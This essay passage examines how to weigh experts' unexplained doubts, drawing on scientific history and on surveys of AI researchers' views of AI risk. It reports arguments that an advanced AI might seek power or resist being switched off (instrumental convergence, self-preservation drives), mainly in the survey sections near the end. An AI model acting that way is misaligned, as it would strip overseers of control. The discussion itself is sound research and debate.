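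A dispute over the same book shows how hard it is to settle whether someone has committed the fallacy. The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog multiplied the probabilities of five stages and got a 2.6% chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, accused him of all three mistakes. The blogger had already answered that his estimate for each stage assumed the earlier safeguards had failed, and that people also make the opposite mistake of forgetting to multiply.

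Harms thinks that intending to do this is not enough. He particularly objects to the blogger's taking an "outside view" at each stage, meaning a cautious estimate that does not depend on the details. He points out that someone who gives humanity what seems a modest 99% chance of surviving superhuman AI in any given year will end up with a 63% chance of extinction within a century. This good example also shows that moderate-sounding numbers can produce alarming totals as easily as reassuring ones.

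People worried about AI can commit the fallacy themselves. In the dialogue *Generalization and the multiple stage fallacy*, an alarmed character says that two dozen things will change once AI systems become stronger than humans, and that humans will not get all of them right on the first try. His opponent replies that multiplying a 95% chance of success for each gives only 29% overall, even if the true chance is 90%. She adds that the same reasoning would have implied that nobody could build a program that makes pictures people enjoy, because it would have to get hands, birds, colours and composition right. Such programs exist because those problems were not independent.

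Listing many routes to disaster has a similar effect, as *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* warns. If twenty independent routes each have a 5% chance, there is a 64% chance that at least one happens. The arithmetic is the same as in the twenty-premise calculation, but here small overestimates for each route add up to a large overestimate of the total risk.

Yudkowsky recommends never estimating probabilities in stages. I think that goes too far. Multiplying the probabilities of the stages gives the right answer if those probabilities are right, and Carlsmith points out that a single overall guess can obscure how many things have to happen. A better precaution is to make both estimates and investigate any large difference between them. Good Judgment's survey asked the superforecasters to do this. Their median overall estimate was 1%, five times the product of their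 median estimates for the six stages. However, a group's medians for the stages need not multiply to its overall median, even if every member's estimates are consistent.

So the multiple-stage fallacy is a reason to check the doubter's numbers, especially her last few. To show that she has committed it, a critic has to say which number is too low or which other route she has missed. If he only cites the fallacy, he too is rejecting an argument without naming its flaw.

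### What is a hunch worth?

The doubter may have no numbers, only a feeling that the argument is wrong. How much that feeling should count depends on how well she can tell unsound arguments from sound ones.

As an illustration, take 1,000 extraordinary claims, of which 10 are true. One expert rejects all of them. She is right 99% of the time, but like the witness who rejects every line-up she has no discrimination, so her verdict on any particular claim is worth nothing. A second expert reacts as follows:

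| | Rejects | Does not reject |
|---|---|---|
| 990 false claims | 950 | 40 |
| 10 true claims | 2 | 8 |

She is right about 958 claims, or 95.8%, so she is less accurate than the first expert. But only two of the 952 claims she rejects are true, so her rejection lowers the probability that a claim is true from 1% to 0.2%. Eight of the 48 claims she does not reject are true, so the probability rises to 17% when she does not reject a claim.

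Scott Alexander's 2022 essay *Heuristics That Almost Always Work* is about people like the first expert. One is a security guard who has learned that noises at night are always the wind, and no longer gets up to look. He is right 99.9% of the time, but a rock with "there are no robbers" written on it would be right just as often. *Rock is Strong*, a reply to the essay, agrees that a rock is fine in some places if all you want is an answer that is almost always right. But the guard's employer wants to hear about the one night when the noise is not the wind.

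The second expert tells us most when she does not reject a claim. Her rejection divides the claim's odds by about five, but her failure to reject it multiplies them by about twenty. The researcher who rejects everything never provides this stronger evidence. So if a researcher known for dismissing wild predictions says she cannot dismiss this one, people should pay more attention than they would to another dismissal.

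A rejection can still matter a good deal to a listener who did not already think the claim unlikely. The second expert's rejection should lower his probability for the claim from 50% to about 17%, or from 5% to about 1% if he already doubted it.

Suppose the second expert rejects an argument, studies it and cannot find the flaw. Her hunch divides the odds that the argument is sound by 4.8, and her failed search raises them by dividing them by 1 minus her detection rate. The two cancel out if that rate is about 79%. A listener should end up more doubtful than he started if she would have found a flaw less often than that, and less doubtful if she would have found it more often, even though she still says the argument is wrong.

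This calculation assumes that the hunch and the search are separate evidence, and that the claim is true exactly when the argument is sound. It probably gives the hunch too much weight, because the expert's good record includes many claims with obvious flaws, and her hunches may be less reliable for the few in which she can find no flaw.

The two experts are also hard to tell apart in practice, because they give the same answer to about 95% of the claims and only the true claims reveal what the first expert misses. In a field where no extraordinary claim has yet come true, an expert who can distinguish true claims from false ones can have almost the same record as one who rejects every claim.

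### When several experts agree

If one rejection cuts the probability from 1% to 0.2%, a second from an equally good and independent expert would cut it to about 0.04%. But if the second expert is only repeating the first, the probability should stay at 0.2%. Most real cases are in between. Two researchers who had the same teachers and worked on the same kinds of system tend to miss the same true claims, even if they have never discussed them.

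There is a standard formula for averages of numerical estimates. If n experts are equally good and the correlation between any two experts' errors is r, their average is as reliable as that of this many independent experts:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If experts' errors have a correlation of 0.5, a hundred experts count as about two independent ones, and even with more experts they would never count as more than two. With a correlation of 0.1, a hundred count as about nine. As when Goldberg averaged psychologists' ratings, adding people reduces only the errors they do not share.

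Expert agreement adds no evidence when the experts rely on a rule the listener has already applied. Alexander imagines someone who is 99.9% sure that an event will not happen because such events almost never do. After several experts all agree, he raises his confidence to 99.999%. But if the experts were relying on the same rule, he should have stayed at 99.9%. Likewise, if a listener has already allowed for the fact that most predictions of doom are false, a sceptical researcher's opinion gives him new evidence only if she knows something more than that.

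Agreement among people who are alarmed should be discounted in the same way. Carlsmith says that the people he talks to most about AI risk are "heavily selected" for being worried about it, and he expects this to distort his thinking in ways that are hard to correct. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he says that the AI company Anthropic already employs so many safety researchers that he takes the danger of group-think seriously, though he decided to join anyway.

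People's judgments are more independent when they are collected before the people talk to one another. Good Judgment had each superforecaster estimate the probabilities of Carlsmith's premises individually, and only later let them question one another and revise their estimates. That prevents copying in the first round, but it doesn't remove the influence of having read the same things for years.

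## How have scientists fared when they rejected what they could not refute?

Scientists in one field have mostly read the same textbooks, so when a whole profession rejects a claim, its members are far from independent judges. Michael Polanyi, who gave the account of tacit knowing and worked as a chemist for decades, thought science could not do without such shared verdicts. In *The Republic of Science*, Polanyi (1962) makes plausibility the first test of a contribution. Cranks, frauds and bunglers keep sending work to journals, and to keep it out, editors often have to refuse a paper merely because its conclusions look unsound in light of current knowledge. Scientists may ignore even a distinguished colleague's paper for the same reason.

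Polanyi's example is a set of simple experiments that Lord Rayleigh, a respected physicist, published in the *Proceedings of the Royal Society* in June 1947. They seemed to show that hydrogen atoms striking a metal wire could each give it up to a hundred electron volts of energy. Two hydrogen atoms release only about 4.5 electron volts when they join to form a molecule. Polanyi thought that the result, if true, would have been far more revolutionary than the discovery of nuclear fission. The physicists he asked could find no fault with the experiments, but none of them believed the result or thought the work worth repeating.

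Polanyi concluded that the physicists had missed nothing by rejecting Rayleigh's result, and in *Personal Knowledge* he suggested a possible explanation of the experiments. His conclusion is a little weaker than it sounds, because the physicists he asked never tested their verdict. The best evidence that they were right is that nothing physicists have since learned about atoms fits the result.

### Polanyi's own rejected theory

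Polanyi had himself had a theory rejected in this way. In 1914 he proposed a theory of adsorption, the process by which gas collects on the surface of a solid, such as the charcoal in a gas mask. He thought the solid's attraction reached some way out from its surface and could hold a thick layer of gas. The American chemist Irving Langmuir soon proposed that the gas formed a layer only one molecule deep, held by forces of very short range.

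According to *The Advantage and Disadvantage of Peripheral Ignorance* (2010), an article on the dispute, Polanyi had not heard of Langmuir's theory when he worked out his own in Hungary. He then moved to Germany and had to defend his theory before leading experts, including Albert Einstein and the chemist Fritz Haber. They objected that it ignored what physicists had learned about the structure of matter. Physicists thought the forces between molecules were electrical, and no electrical force they knew would behave as Polanyi's theory required. He later recalled that the occasion had nearly ended his career.

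In 1930 Polanyi and the physicist Fritz London used the new quantum mechanics to show that an attraction of the right kind does exist. Most chemists still took little notice for about two more decades. Chemists today use both theories, Langmuir's mainly for gases that bond chemically to a surface and Polanyi's for porous materials such as activated charcoal.

Polanyi nevertheless defended the system that had done this to him, writing in the journal *Science* in 1963. Jones's *Orthodoxy and Dissent* reprints a passage in which Polanyi insists that science needs an orthodoxy "which can permit only a limited degree of dissent" and objects to Bertrand Russell's claim that science succeeded by replacing authority with observation and inference. Polanyi wanted scientists to admit both that authority was a constant danger to scientific progress and that science could not function without it.

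His reason was that nobody can check more than a tiny part of science. *The Republic of Science* explains how specialists can still form a shared opinion. Each can judge her own subject and some neighbouring ones, whose specialists can judge their own neighbours, and these overlaps link astronomy to medicine. This is a good reason to trust a scientific consensus where the overlaps exist. It is a weaker reason to trust a verdict on an argument that runs from machine learning through company strategy to world politics, because few people in any of these fields can judge work in the next.

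### How a system of belief protects itself

One objection is that such an authority could protect an error indefinitely. Polanyi himself gave the best example in *The Stability Of Beliefs* (1952), which describes the Azande, a people of central Africa whom the anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard studied. The Azande settled questions by giving poison to a fowl and seeing whether it died. If this oracle answered "yes" and then "no" to the same question, they had at least eight explanations ready, such as that someone had gathered the wrong poison or broken a taboo.

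Polanyi thought that three habits protected the Azande's belief. The first, which he called circularity, was to answer each objection by relying on other beliefs that nobody was questioning at that moment. The second was to keep a stock of extra explanations for awkward cases, which he called an epicyclical reserve after the extra circles that astronomers once added to the planets' orbits. The third was suppressed nucleation. A rival idea needs many supporting facts before it looks credible, but the Azande dismissed each fact as it came, so the facts never accumulated.

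He found the same habits in chemistry. In the 1880s Svante Arrhenius proposed that salts split into charged particles when they dissolve. His theory included a law that clearly did not hold for common salt. For more than thirty years chemists measured the discrepancies, printed them in textbooks and called them "anomalies", without doubting the law.

Chemists treated H. B. Baker's experiments in the opposite way. From 1894 Baker reported that extreme drying could stop chemical reactions that are normally very fast. Some of his samples took up to three years to dry, so when other chemists failed to get his results, he could reasonably reply that they had not dried theirs enough. Chemists accepted the effect for decades, then lost interest when it no longer fitted their understanding of reactions, though nobody had disproved or even retested it. Polanyi compared the chemists' attitude to that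 of the Azande, who saw no point in trying the poison without the ritual words.

In *“Conquer or Die”?*, Rutledge cites more such cases from *Personal Knowledge*, including the French Academy's eighteenth-century refusal to believe in meteorites.

Polanyi answers the objection directly. Scientists and the Azande select facts for attention in the same way, he writes, but "I believe that science is more often right in its application of it". He adds that nobody can fully justify this preference for science without declaring a personal belief in it. This is a weak answer to someone who doubts a particular scientific verdict, since a Zande could say the same about the oracle.

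*The Republic of Science* contains a better reply. Scientific training teaches people the accepted view partly so that they can later find their own grounds for opposing it, and the profession rewards those who do so successfully. Chemists eventually replaced Arrhenius's law for strong salts, once someone worked out a better theory. But this reply defends a policy, and a policy can be good even if many of the verdicts it produces are wrong. It also assumes that there is time to correct them, as there was in surface chemistry, where going several decades without Polanyi's theory did little harm.

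### Kelvin and the age of the Earth

In 1862 William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin and perhaps the most admired physicist of the nineteenth century, announced that the Earth was between about 20 million and 400 million years old. Many geologists had been assuming that it could be as old as they liked.

Kelvin supposed that the Earth had begun as a uniformly hot ball and had been losing heat through its surface ever since. The outer rock cools first, and as the cooled layer thickens, the temperature rises more gently with depth. Anyone who measures how fast it rises today can therefore work out how long the cooling has lasted:

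age = T² ÷ (π × κ × G²)

T is how much hotter the Earth was at the start than its surface is now, κ measures how easily heat spreads through rock, and G is the rise in temperature per metre of depth. Kelvin took T to be about 3,900°C and G to be 36°C per kilometre, which gives an age of about 100 million years. Because G is squared, halving it quadruples the calculated age, which explains most of his wide range. He also calculated that the Sun could not have shone for more than about 100 million years on any source of energy then known. He became more confident in both results because they agreed.

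Most geologists could not follow Kelvin's mathematics. England, Molnar and Richter (American Scientist, 2007) quote an 1867 conversation in which the geologist Andrew Ramsay told Kelvin that ten billion years would not be too long for geological history. Ramsay said he was as incapable of judging the physicists' reasons as Kelvin was of judging the geologists'. Kelvin answered, "You can understand the physicists' reasoning perfectly if you give your mind to it."

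In 1869 the biologist Thomas Huxley defended the geologists against Kelvin. According to Burchfield's *Lord Kelvin and the Age of the Earth* (1975), Huxley could not answer Kelvin's objections in substance. He argued instead that it made little practical difference to geology whether Kelvin was right. In his reply, *Of Geological Dynamics* (1869), Kelvin noted with satisfaction that Huxley now thought geology could manage with one, two or three hundred million years. He also asked his opponents to examine the evidence properly and stop treating the question as a matter of opinion or faith.

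Yet the geologists had reasons, which Geikie (1899) set out for the British Association for the Advancement of Science in *Address to the Geological Section*. Wind, water and living things change the Earth slowly today. Physicists replied that everything must have happened faster when the Earth was hotter, but Geikie found no trace of this in the rocks. The Alps are young, yet as grand as any older range whose remains survive. In the very old Torridon Sandstone of north-west Scotland, gentle water had rounded the pebbles and left ripples in the sand, as it would on a lake shore now. Early corals and shellfish were no sturdier than later ones, so they had probably not lived in rougher seas. Geikie could not show where Kelvin's calculation went wrong, but he pointed out that it rested on assumptions that some physicists also doubted.

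Geikie rejected much less than people often suppose. By 1899 Kelvin had reduced his estimate of the Earth's age to between 20 and 40 million years, and Geikie refused to accept that reduced figure. He had agreed to 100 million years in 1868 and still thought that was enough time for all the layered rocks to form, though he was willing to allow more if the fossil experts needed it. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, and the Torridon Sandstone alone is about a billion years old. Ramsay declined to engage with the physics at all, yet he came closer to the truth than Geikie, who took it seriously. But Ramsay was also defending a science that set no limit on the Earth's age, and Kelvin was right that there had to be one.

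John Perry, an engineer who had once been Kelvin's assistant, found the flaw in 1894. After failing to persuade Kelvin privately, he published in *Nature* in 1895. Perry wrote that he used to tell geologist friends it was "hopeless to expect that Lord Kelvin should have made an error in calculation", so he examined the assumptions. Kelvin had assumed that heat moves through the deep Earth no more easily than through the rock near the surface. If the interior can flow, even very slowly, it carries heat upwards and keeps the outer rock warm for far longer. With a solid outer layer 50 kilometres thick over a well-mixed interior, Perry's model fits the measured temperatures for any age of the Earth up to two or three billion years.

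Hardly anyone understood him. Biologists welcomed his conclusion and freely admitted that they could not follow his argument. Then in 1904 the physicist Ernest Rutherford suggested that Kelvin had gone wrong by not knowing about radioactivity, which heats the Earth from inside. Most geologists still believe this, and Burchfield too wrote that radioactivity destroyed the basis of Kelvin's calculations. But England and colleagues show that adding radioactive heat to Kelvin's model barely changes the age it gives. In his model, only heat from the outermost 100 kilometres or so can reach the surface in 100 million years, and that layer holds only about 5% of the rock that produces it. (An unknown source of energy, nuclear fusion, does explain his mistake about the Sun.)

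The 33 years that passed before anyone published the flaw in Kelvin's argument were only weak evidence in its favour. Geologists were very unlikely to detect mistakes in the theory of heat, and few of the people better able to detect them looked. England and colleagues say that nobody before Perry really put their mind to Kelvin's reasoning. The geologists treated their own failure to name a flaw as a reason to give up most of the Earth's history, although it mainly reflected their lack of expertise in physics.

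### Neutrinos that seemed to outrun light

In September 2011 the OPERA collaboration, a team of physicists working under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy, announced that neutrinos seemed to travel faster than light. Neutrinos are particles that pass through rock almost unhindered, and the team had timed them over about 730 kilometres from the CERN laboratory near Geneva. They seemed to arrive 60 billionths of a second sooner than light would have. The team did not quite believe the result. They had spent months looking for a mistake, and they asked other physicists to help.

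Most physicists were sure that there was an error in OPERA's measurement of neutrinos travelling faster than light. Jim Al-Khalili, a British physicist, promised to eat his boxer shorts on live television if the result held up. The critics had never seen the equipment and could not say what was wrong with it, but they had good general reasons to doubt the result. Einstein's theory of relativity had passed a century of tests, many with particles travelling at nearly the speed of light. In 1987, light and neutrinos from a star that exploded 168,000 light years away had reached the Earth within hours of each other. At the speed OPERA reported, the neutrinos would have arrived about four years before the light. This was not conclusive, because they had far less energy than OPERA's neutrinos. Andrew Cohen and Sheldon Glashow also calculated that neutrinos travelling faster than light would lose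 much of their energy on the way, and those reaching Italy had not.

Some people did name a flaw, and they were mostly wrong. One widely reported paper attributed the result to the motion of the satellites used to synchronise the clocks, but the satellite system already corrects for that. Others suspected that the neutrino pulses were too long to time precisely. The team repeated the experiment in November with very short pulses and got the same result.

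In February 2012, five months after the announcement, the team reported that a badly connected optical cable had delayed the time signal to their clock by about 73 billionths of a second. A smaller fault in the clock had partly hidden the effect. Later measurements agreed with the speed of light. Critics who had said only that there must be a mistake somewhere did better than those who had proposed a specific one. No outsider could have found the loose cable by reading the paper, so the critics' failure to find it was no evidence for the result.

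### A $200,000 bet against a proof

In August 2010 Vinay Deolalikar, a researcher at Hewlett-Packard, circulated a manuscript of about a hundred pages that claimed to settle P versus NP, the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. The Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars for an answer. Deolalikar's answer was no, or P ≠ NP, which nearly all specialists already believed.

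Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had not studied the manuscript in detail when people began asking him about it. He announced on his blog that if Deolalikar won the prize for this proof, he would add $200,000 of his own, which he could not easily afford. He stood to gain no money from the offer, and if he had thought he had even a 1% chance of having to pay, it would have cost him $2,000 on average.

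Aaronson's reasons were better evidence for his judgment than the offer, which showed only that he was sincere. Many people had claimed to settle P versus NP, and all had failed. Mathematicians had also proved that several broad families of method could never settle it. In 2008 Aaronson had published a list of signs that a claimed mathematical breakthrough is wrong. One sign was that the method, if it worked, would also seem to prove something stronger and perhaps false.

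Within days, other readers raised that worry. Deolalikar's argument relied on how the solutions of a certain hard problem are spread out. The solutions of a related problem are spread out in much the same way, but computers can solve that one quickly with a version of school algebra. A proof that applied equally to both would "prove" that an easy problem is hard. This objection is a strong reason to think that a proof fails, though it does not locate the faulty step. About a week after the manuscript appeared, the logician Neil Immerman identified serious gaps. One was that a part of the proof meant to cover every fast method of computing covered only a limited class of them.

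Aaronson was right about the proof, but he agreed with its conclusion, as most of his colleagues did, so his case is not a model for someone who rejects an argument because she thinks its conclusion is false. It also shows how quickly a flaw can turn up when the work is fully public and dozens of experts want to find it.

### Continental drift

The German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that the continents had once been joined and later moved apart. The coasts of Africa and South America fit together, and matching rock formations turn up on both sides of the Atlantic. So do the same fossils, including those of a small freshwater reptile that could hardly have swum across.

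Most geologists, especially in Britain and the United States, rejected continental drift for about fifty years. They had specific objections. Wegener had suggested that tides and the Earth's rotation moved the continents, but the British geophysicist Harold Jeffreys calculated that these forces were far too weak. Jeffreys also argued that the rock of the ocean floor was too strong for continents to push through. He was right about the forces, and continents do not push through the ocean floor.

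The critics had much more trouble with the evidence that the continents had moved. Many explained the fossils by supposing that animals had crossed on land bridges that later sank. Wegener pointed out that continental rock is lighter than the rock beneath it, so a bridge made of it should not sink. In the 1960s, magnetic patterns in the ocean floor showed that new floor forms along mid-ocean ridges and spreads outwards, and within a few years geologists accepted that continents move. Continents and the ocean floor next to them move together as parts of large plates, while the hot rock below slowly flows.

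Perry had proposed that flow in 1895. England and colleagues think that if scientists had absorbed his argument, they could hardly have kept insisting that the continents were fixed. Kelvin knew from the tides that the Earth is as rigid as steel, and Wegener's opponents also relied on its strength. Both were right about how rock behaves over hours or days, but nobody had tested its behaviour over millions of years.

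Wegener's critics had refuted his explanation of why continents move and concluded that they do not.

### Doubts based on tested theory and doubts based on habit

Physicists rejected OPERA's result because it contradicted a theory that had passed many tests, and Wegener's opponents thought they were doing the same. The two cases differ in whether anyone had tested the theory under the conditions the new claim was about.

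| Rejected claim | Main reason for rejecting it | Tested under the relevant conditions? | Was the claim right? | Time to locate the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rayleigh's energetic atoms (1947) | Far too much energy for atoms | Yes | Almost certainly not | Never settled |
| Polanyi's adsorption theory (1914) | No known force could do it | No, the theory of such forces was incomplete | Yes, for many materials | No fatal flaw |
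| Kelvin's young Earth (1862) | Rocks and fossils record slow change | Partly, from present rates and old rocks | No | 33 years |
| Deolalikar's proof (2010) | Past failures; it seemed to prove too much | Yes | The proof failed | About a week |
| OPERA's fast neutrinos (2011) | Conflict with relativity | Yes | No | 5 months |
| Continental drift (1912) | No known force; rock too strong | No, not over millions of years | Yes, but not its mechanism | Mechanism soon, no flaw in the main claim |

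Rejecting a claim because no known cause could produce the effect is only as reliable as the field's knowledge of possible causes. Scientists wrongly rejected Polanyi's and Wegener's theories for this reason, and Kelvin made the same mistake when he assumed that the Sun had no unknown source of energy. Similar reasoning was sound against Rayleigh's claim, because by 1947 physicists knew a great deal about how much energy a hydrogen atom can carry.

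Some doubts aren't based on any theory. When Arrhenius was a student, he took his new idea to his professor, Per Teodor Cleve, who said it was very interesting and then said goodbye. Cleve later explained that chemists were always forming theories and nearly all of them soon disappeared, so this one probably would too. His reasoning was statistically sound, but it would have applied to any theory, and this one later won Arrhenius a Nobel Prize.

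Someone who doubts a claim but can't find its flaw can ask what else would have to be wrong if the claim were true. The physicists who doubted OPERA could have answered at length, starting with relativity and the evidence from the exploding star. Even those who shrugged off Rayleigh's paper could probably have explained, if pressed, why a hundred electron volts was absurd. Cleve could not have named anything in chemistry that would have to be wrong. Critics who seem inarticulate because they can't locate an error may have plenty to say when asked this question.

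Polanyi's test of plausibility also works better for claims about nature than for predictions about technology. On a BBC radio programme in January 1945, someone asked him and Russell what technical uses Einstein's theory of relativity might have, and neither could think of any. Seven months later the first atomic bombs fell on Japan, which Polanyi counted as one such use. Both men understood relativity well enough, but they could not have learned from the theory what governments and engineers were doing with physics that year.

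### Why these cases give no success rate

Four of the six rejections in the table were right, but this does not mean that two-thirds of all such rejections are. People retell these stories because something striking happened in them. Polanyi chose Rayleigh's experiments to illustrate a point he already believed, and people remember Wegener largely because he turned out to be right. Scientists also reject a great many bad papers that no one writes about, and leaving these out makes rejection look less reliable than it is. They may also have rejected good ideas that nobody revived, and leaving those out would make rejection look more reliable than it is.

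A complete list of cases would be better, and something close to one exists for P versus NP. The computer scientist Gerhard Woeginger kept a public list of more than a hundred claimed solutions, none of which specialists accepted. Someone who rejected every entry unread would have had a perfect record without being able to tell a sound proof from a flawed one.

### Proofs that a computer can check

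Mathematicians can now settle such disputes without relying on anyone's instinct. Aaronson reported in a blog post, "I've been drinking wine in my kitchen" (November 2026), that Anthropic and then OpenAI had released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP on November 23. The problem, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP, had been open since the late 1970s. In "VP ≠ VNP" (November 2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow called the result the year's most important in computational complexity so far.

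The theorem compares two ways of combining the numbers in a square grid. For a grid with a and b in the top row and c and d below, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. The two differ only in their plus and minus signs in larger grids too. Known methods can calculate the determinant quickly, even for a very large grid. The proofs establish that no such method exists for the permanent, because the number of additions and multiplications it needs grows faster than any fixed power of the grid's size.

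A specialist who heard only that someone had proved VP ≠ VNP would once have had good reason to be dismissive, as Aaronson was in 2010. This time she would have been wrong. Both proofs come with versions for Lean, a program that checks whether every step follows from the basic rules of mathematics. Fatigue, tedium and an author's reputation don't affect its checks, and it catches close to 100% of mistaken steps.

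That leaves very little room for a contrary hunch. A doubter can still ask whether the Lean statement really means VP ≠ VNP, but specialists can check this by reading the statement and its definitions, which are far shorter than the proof. If the statement is correct, her feeling that the proof must fail somewhere is no longer a reason to doubt the theorem.

A proof assistant can check only part of an argument about AI risk. If someone put Carlsmith's six premises into Lean, the program would confirm that the conclusion follows from them, which hardly anyone disputes. It could not determine whether safe systems are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive to deploy, or whether humanity would notice in time that it was losing control. To assess those premises, people still have to rely on evidence and on one another's judgment, including the judgment of researchers who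 cannot fully explain it.

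## What do AI researchers who doubt the risk say when they are asked?

Few AI researchers who doubt that AI could end human control of the future have published their reasons, so other people have asked them.

### An hour with an interviewer in 2022

In early 2022, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers for up to an hour each. Nearly all had published at one of two leading machine-learning conferences. Gates presented two arguments. The first was that a highly capable system may not pursue exactly what its designers intended, which would be dangerous. The second was that such a system would have an incentive to avoid being switched off, because it could not achieve its goals once it was off.

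Maheen Shermohammed and Gates analysed the conversations in *Interviews with 97 AI Researchers* (2023). The researchers were fairly evenly split on both arguments, and those who disagreed usually gave a reason. Some expected engineers to solve the first problem in the normal course of their work or catch it in testing. Others pointed out that people's aims don't fully match one another's either, and society still functions. They mostly answered the second argument by saying that nobody would give a powerful system an objective that made it resist being switched off, or that people would be watching it. About a fifth thought humanity would never build AI as general as human intelligence, mainly because they could not see how the methods of the time would lead to it.

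Most of these objections amount to rejecting a premise of Carlsmith's argument. Researchers who think general AI will never exist reject the first premise, and those who trust testing reject the third, which is about how hard safe systems are to build. So these doubters could say roughly where they disagreed once an interviewer had set out the argument and given them time.

About three-quarters of them had heard of AI safety in some form, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment, the field that works on the first problem. Five or six months later, 51% said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. Those are high figures for one conversation, but a lasting effect on beliefs does not necessarily mean a change of mind, and people tend to be polite when an interviewer asks whether the interview mattered.

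The interviews are now dated. Conitzer (2026), an academic AI researcher, writes in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* that it has become very hard to find a concrete task that his colleagues would confidently say will remain out of AI's reach for long. If a researcher told Gates that general AI was not in sight, others can check that reason against what has happened since, but if she said only that the argument was wrong, nobody, including her, can tell whether her reason still holds.

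### Tools or agents?

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, turned objections from 42 of Gates's transcripts into statements that people could agree or disagree with. Field emailed 1,090 people and got 111 responses. Most of those invited had published at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference. About 100 were doctoral students, about 20 were Field's LinkedIn contacts, and most of the safety researchers came from a fellowship in Cambridge that also supported the survey.

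The table shows some of the results. The last three columns are averages on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which Field defined as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

| Statement | Share agreeing | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.7 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
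| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 51% | 3.7 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.6 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.9 | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.6 | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.3 | 2.9 | 2.7 |

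The safety researchers stand out, but there were very few of them, probably only seven, since their averages before rounding are all multiples of one-seventh.

Field found two clusters of answers and called them "AI as controllable tool" and "AI as uncontrollable agent". People who thought future AIs would be tools also tended to think the risks were overstated and that an off switch would be enough. People who expected AIs to develop a drive to preserve themselves tended to want researchers to worry about catastrophe.

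These are clusters of opinions, though, and many people held some from each. If the same people answered both questions, at least 20% must have agreed both that catastrophic risks are overstated and that technical researchers should be concerned about them, because 43% and 77% add up to 120%. The two views are consistent, since a person can think that newspapers exaggerate the danger of house fires and still want a smoke alarm.

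### Do the doubters just not know the argument?

Field's most quoted finding is about instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals because these help with almost anything. A system told to cure a disease and one told to win at chess would both do better if nobody switched them off and they had more computing power. Instrumental convergence is the second argument Gates put to people, and Carlsmith relies on it to explain why a system might seek power that nobody meant it to have.

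In Field's survey, 21% of the experts said that they knew instrumental convergence well or knew a fair amount about it, while 63% had either never heard of it or heard only the name. The paper's summary overstates the unfamiliarity by saying that only 21% had heard of it. The least concerned experts tended to be the least familiar with this and other safety terms. Field suggests that some scepticism may therefore come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it.

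That may be true of some people, but the connection is weak. The correlation between knowing the term and thinking the risks are overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in people's answers. Among those who knew the term, 29% thought future AIs would be tools without goals of their own, compared with 41% of the rest. Only about 23 people knew the term, so the difference amounts to about three people's answers.

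The cause could also run the other way. A researcher who thinks the danger is imaginary has little reason to read about it and so never learns its vocabulary. People who can define "transubstantiation" are more likely than others to be Catholic, but that doesn't mean learning the definition converted them. Field's sample also included a handful of safety researchers, who were worried and had to know the terms for their work. They alone would have produced some correlation between knowing the terms and worrying.

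Knowing a term is also not the same as understanding the argument behind it. In the sample, 51% agreed that advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation, but 63% did not know the term "instrumental convergence", which names the main reason to expect this. At least 14% must therefore have agreed without knowing the term. Someone else might recognise it from a conference talk and be unable to say what follows from it.

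Field also ran a small experiment, which can separate these explanations better than a correlation can. Each participant read one of four randomly assigned passages. Three were warnings: one by the computer scientist Stuart Russell about AI alignment, one by the software engineer Bill Joy about dangerous technologies in general, and one by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, about AI in the near future. The fourth was a magazine article about AI that did not mention extinction. If doubters simply didn't know the argument, reading it should have made them more worried. Concern rose slightly, but the changes were too small to distinguish from chance.

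This is only weak evidence against unfamiliarity as the main cause of doubt, because the reading took under five minutes and the 87 people who got that far were divided among four passages. Gates's interviews seem to have changed beliefs more, perhaps because people learn more when they can ask questions for an hour than when they read a page, or because Gates asked people whether their beliefs had changed, whereas Field measured the change.

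Some participants explained what they disliked about the reading. One complained that it extrapolated from a graph, and added that by the same reasoning engineers would eventually make transistors smaller than physics allows. Physical limits are a good reason to expect a trend to end, but they don't help predict when. Another complained of "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events", which is closer to rejecting the argument without giving a reason. Asked separately about misconceptions, a third wrote that language models are "non-agential and have no intrinsic motivations or objectives". This objection is specific enough to test, and later evidence counts against at least part of it. Conitzer lists tool use and coherent work over long periods among the abilities of today's leading systems.

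### Why 3% and 5% can both be right

Two much larger surveys seem to disagree about how many researchers worry about extinction at all. For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues emailed a survey to almost 100,000 people who had published AI papers. They ran it from University College London in June and July 2024 and analysed 4,260 responses. The survey included the open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Of the 3,718 people who answered it, 3.4% named existential risk. More people named malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and lost jobs (7.1%).

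Karanam, who did most of the sorting of the answers, notes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that this figure "doesn't tell the full story", because other respondents worried about whether people could control or align advanced AI. The team counted those answers separately, at 4.0%. Adding them and the small categories for advanced AI and human disempowerment brings the total to at most 10.4%.

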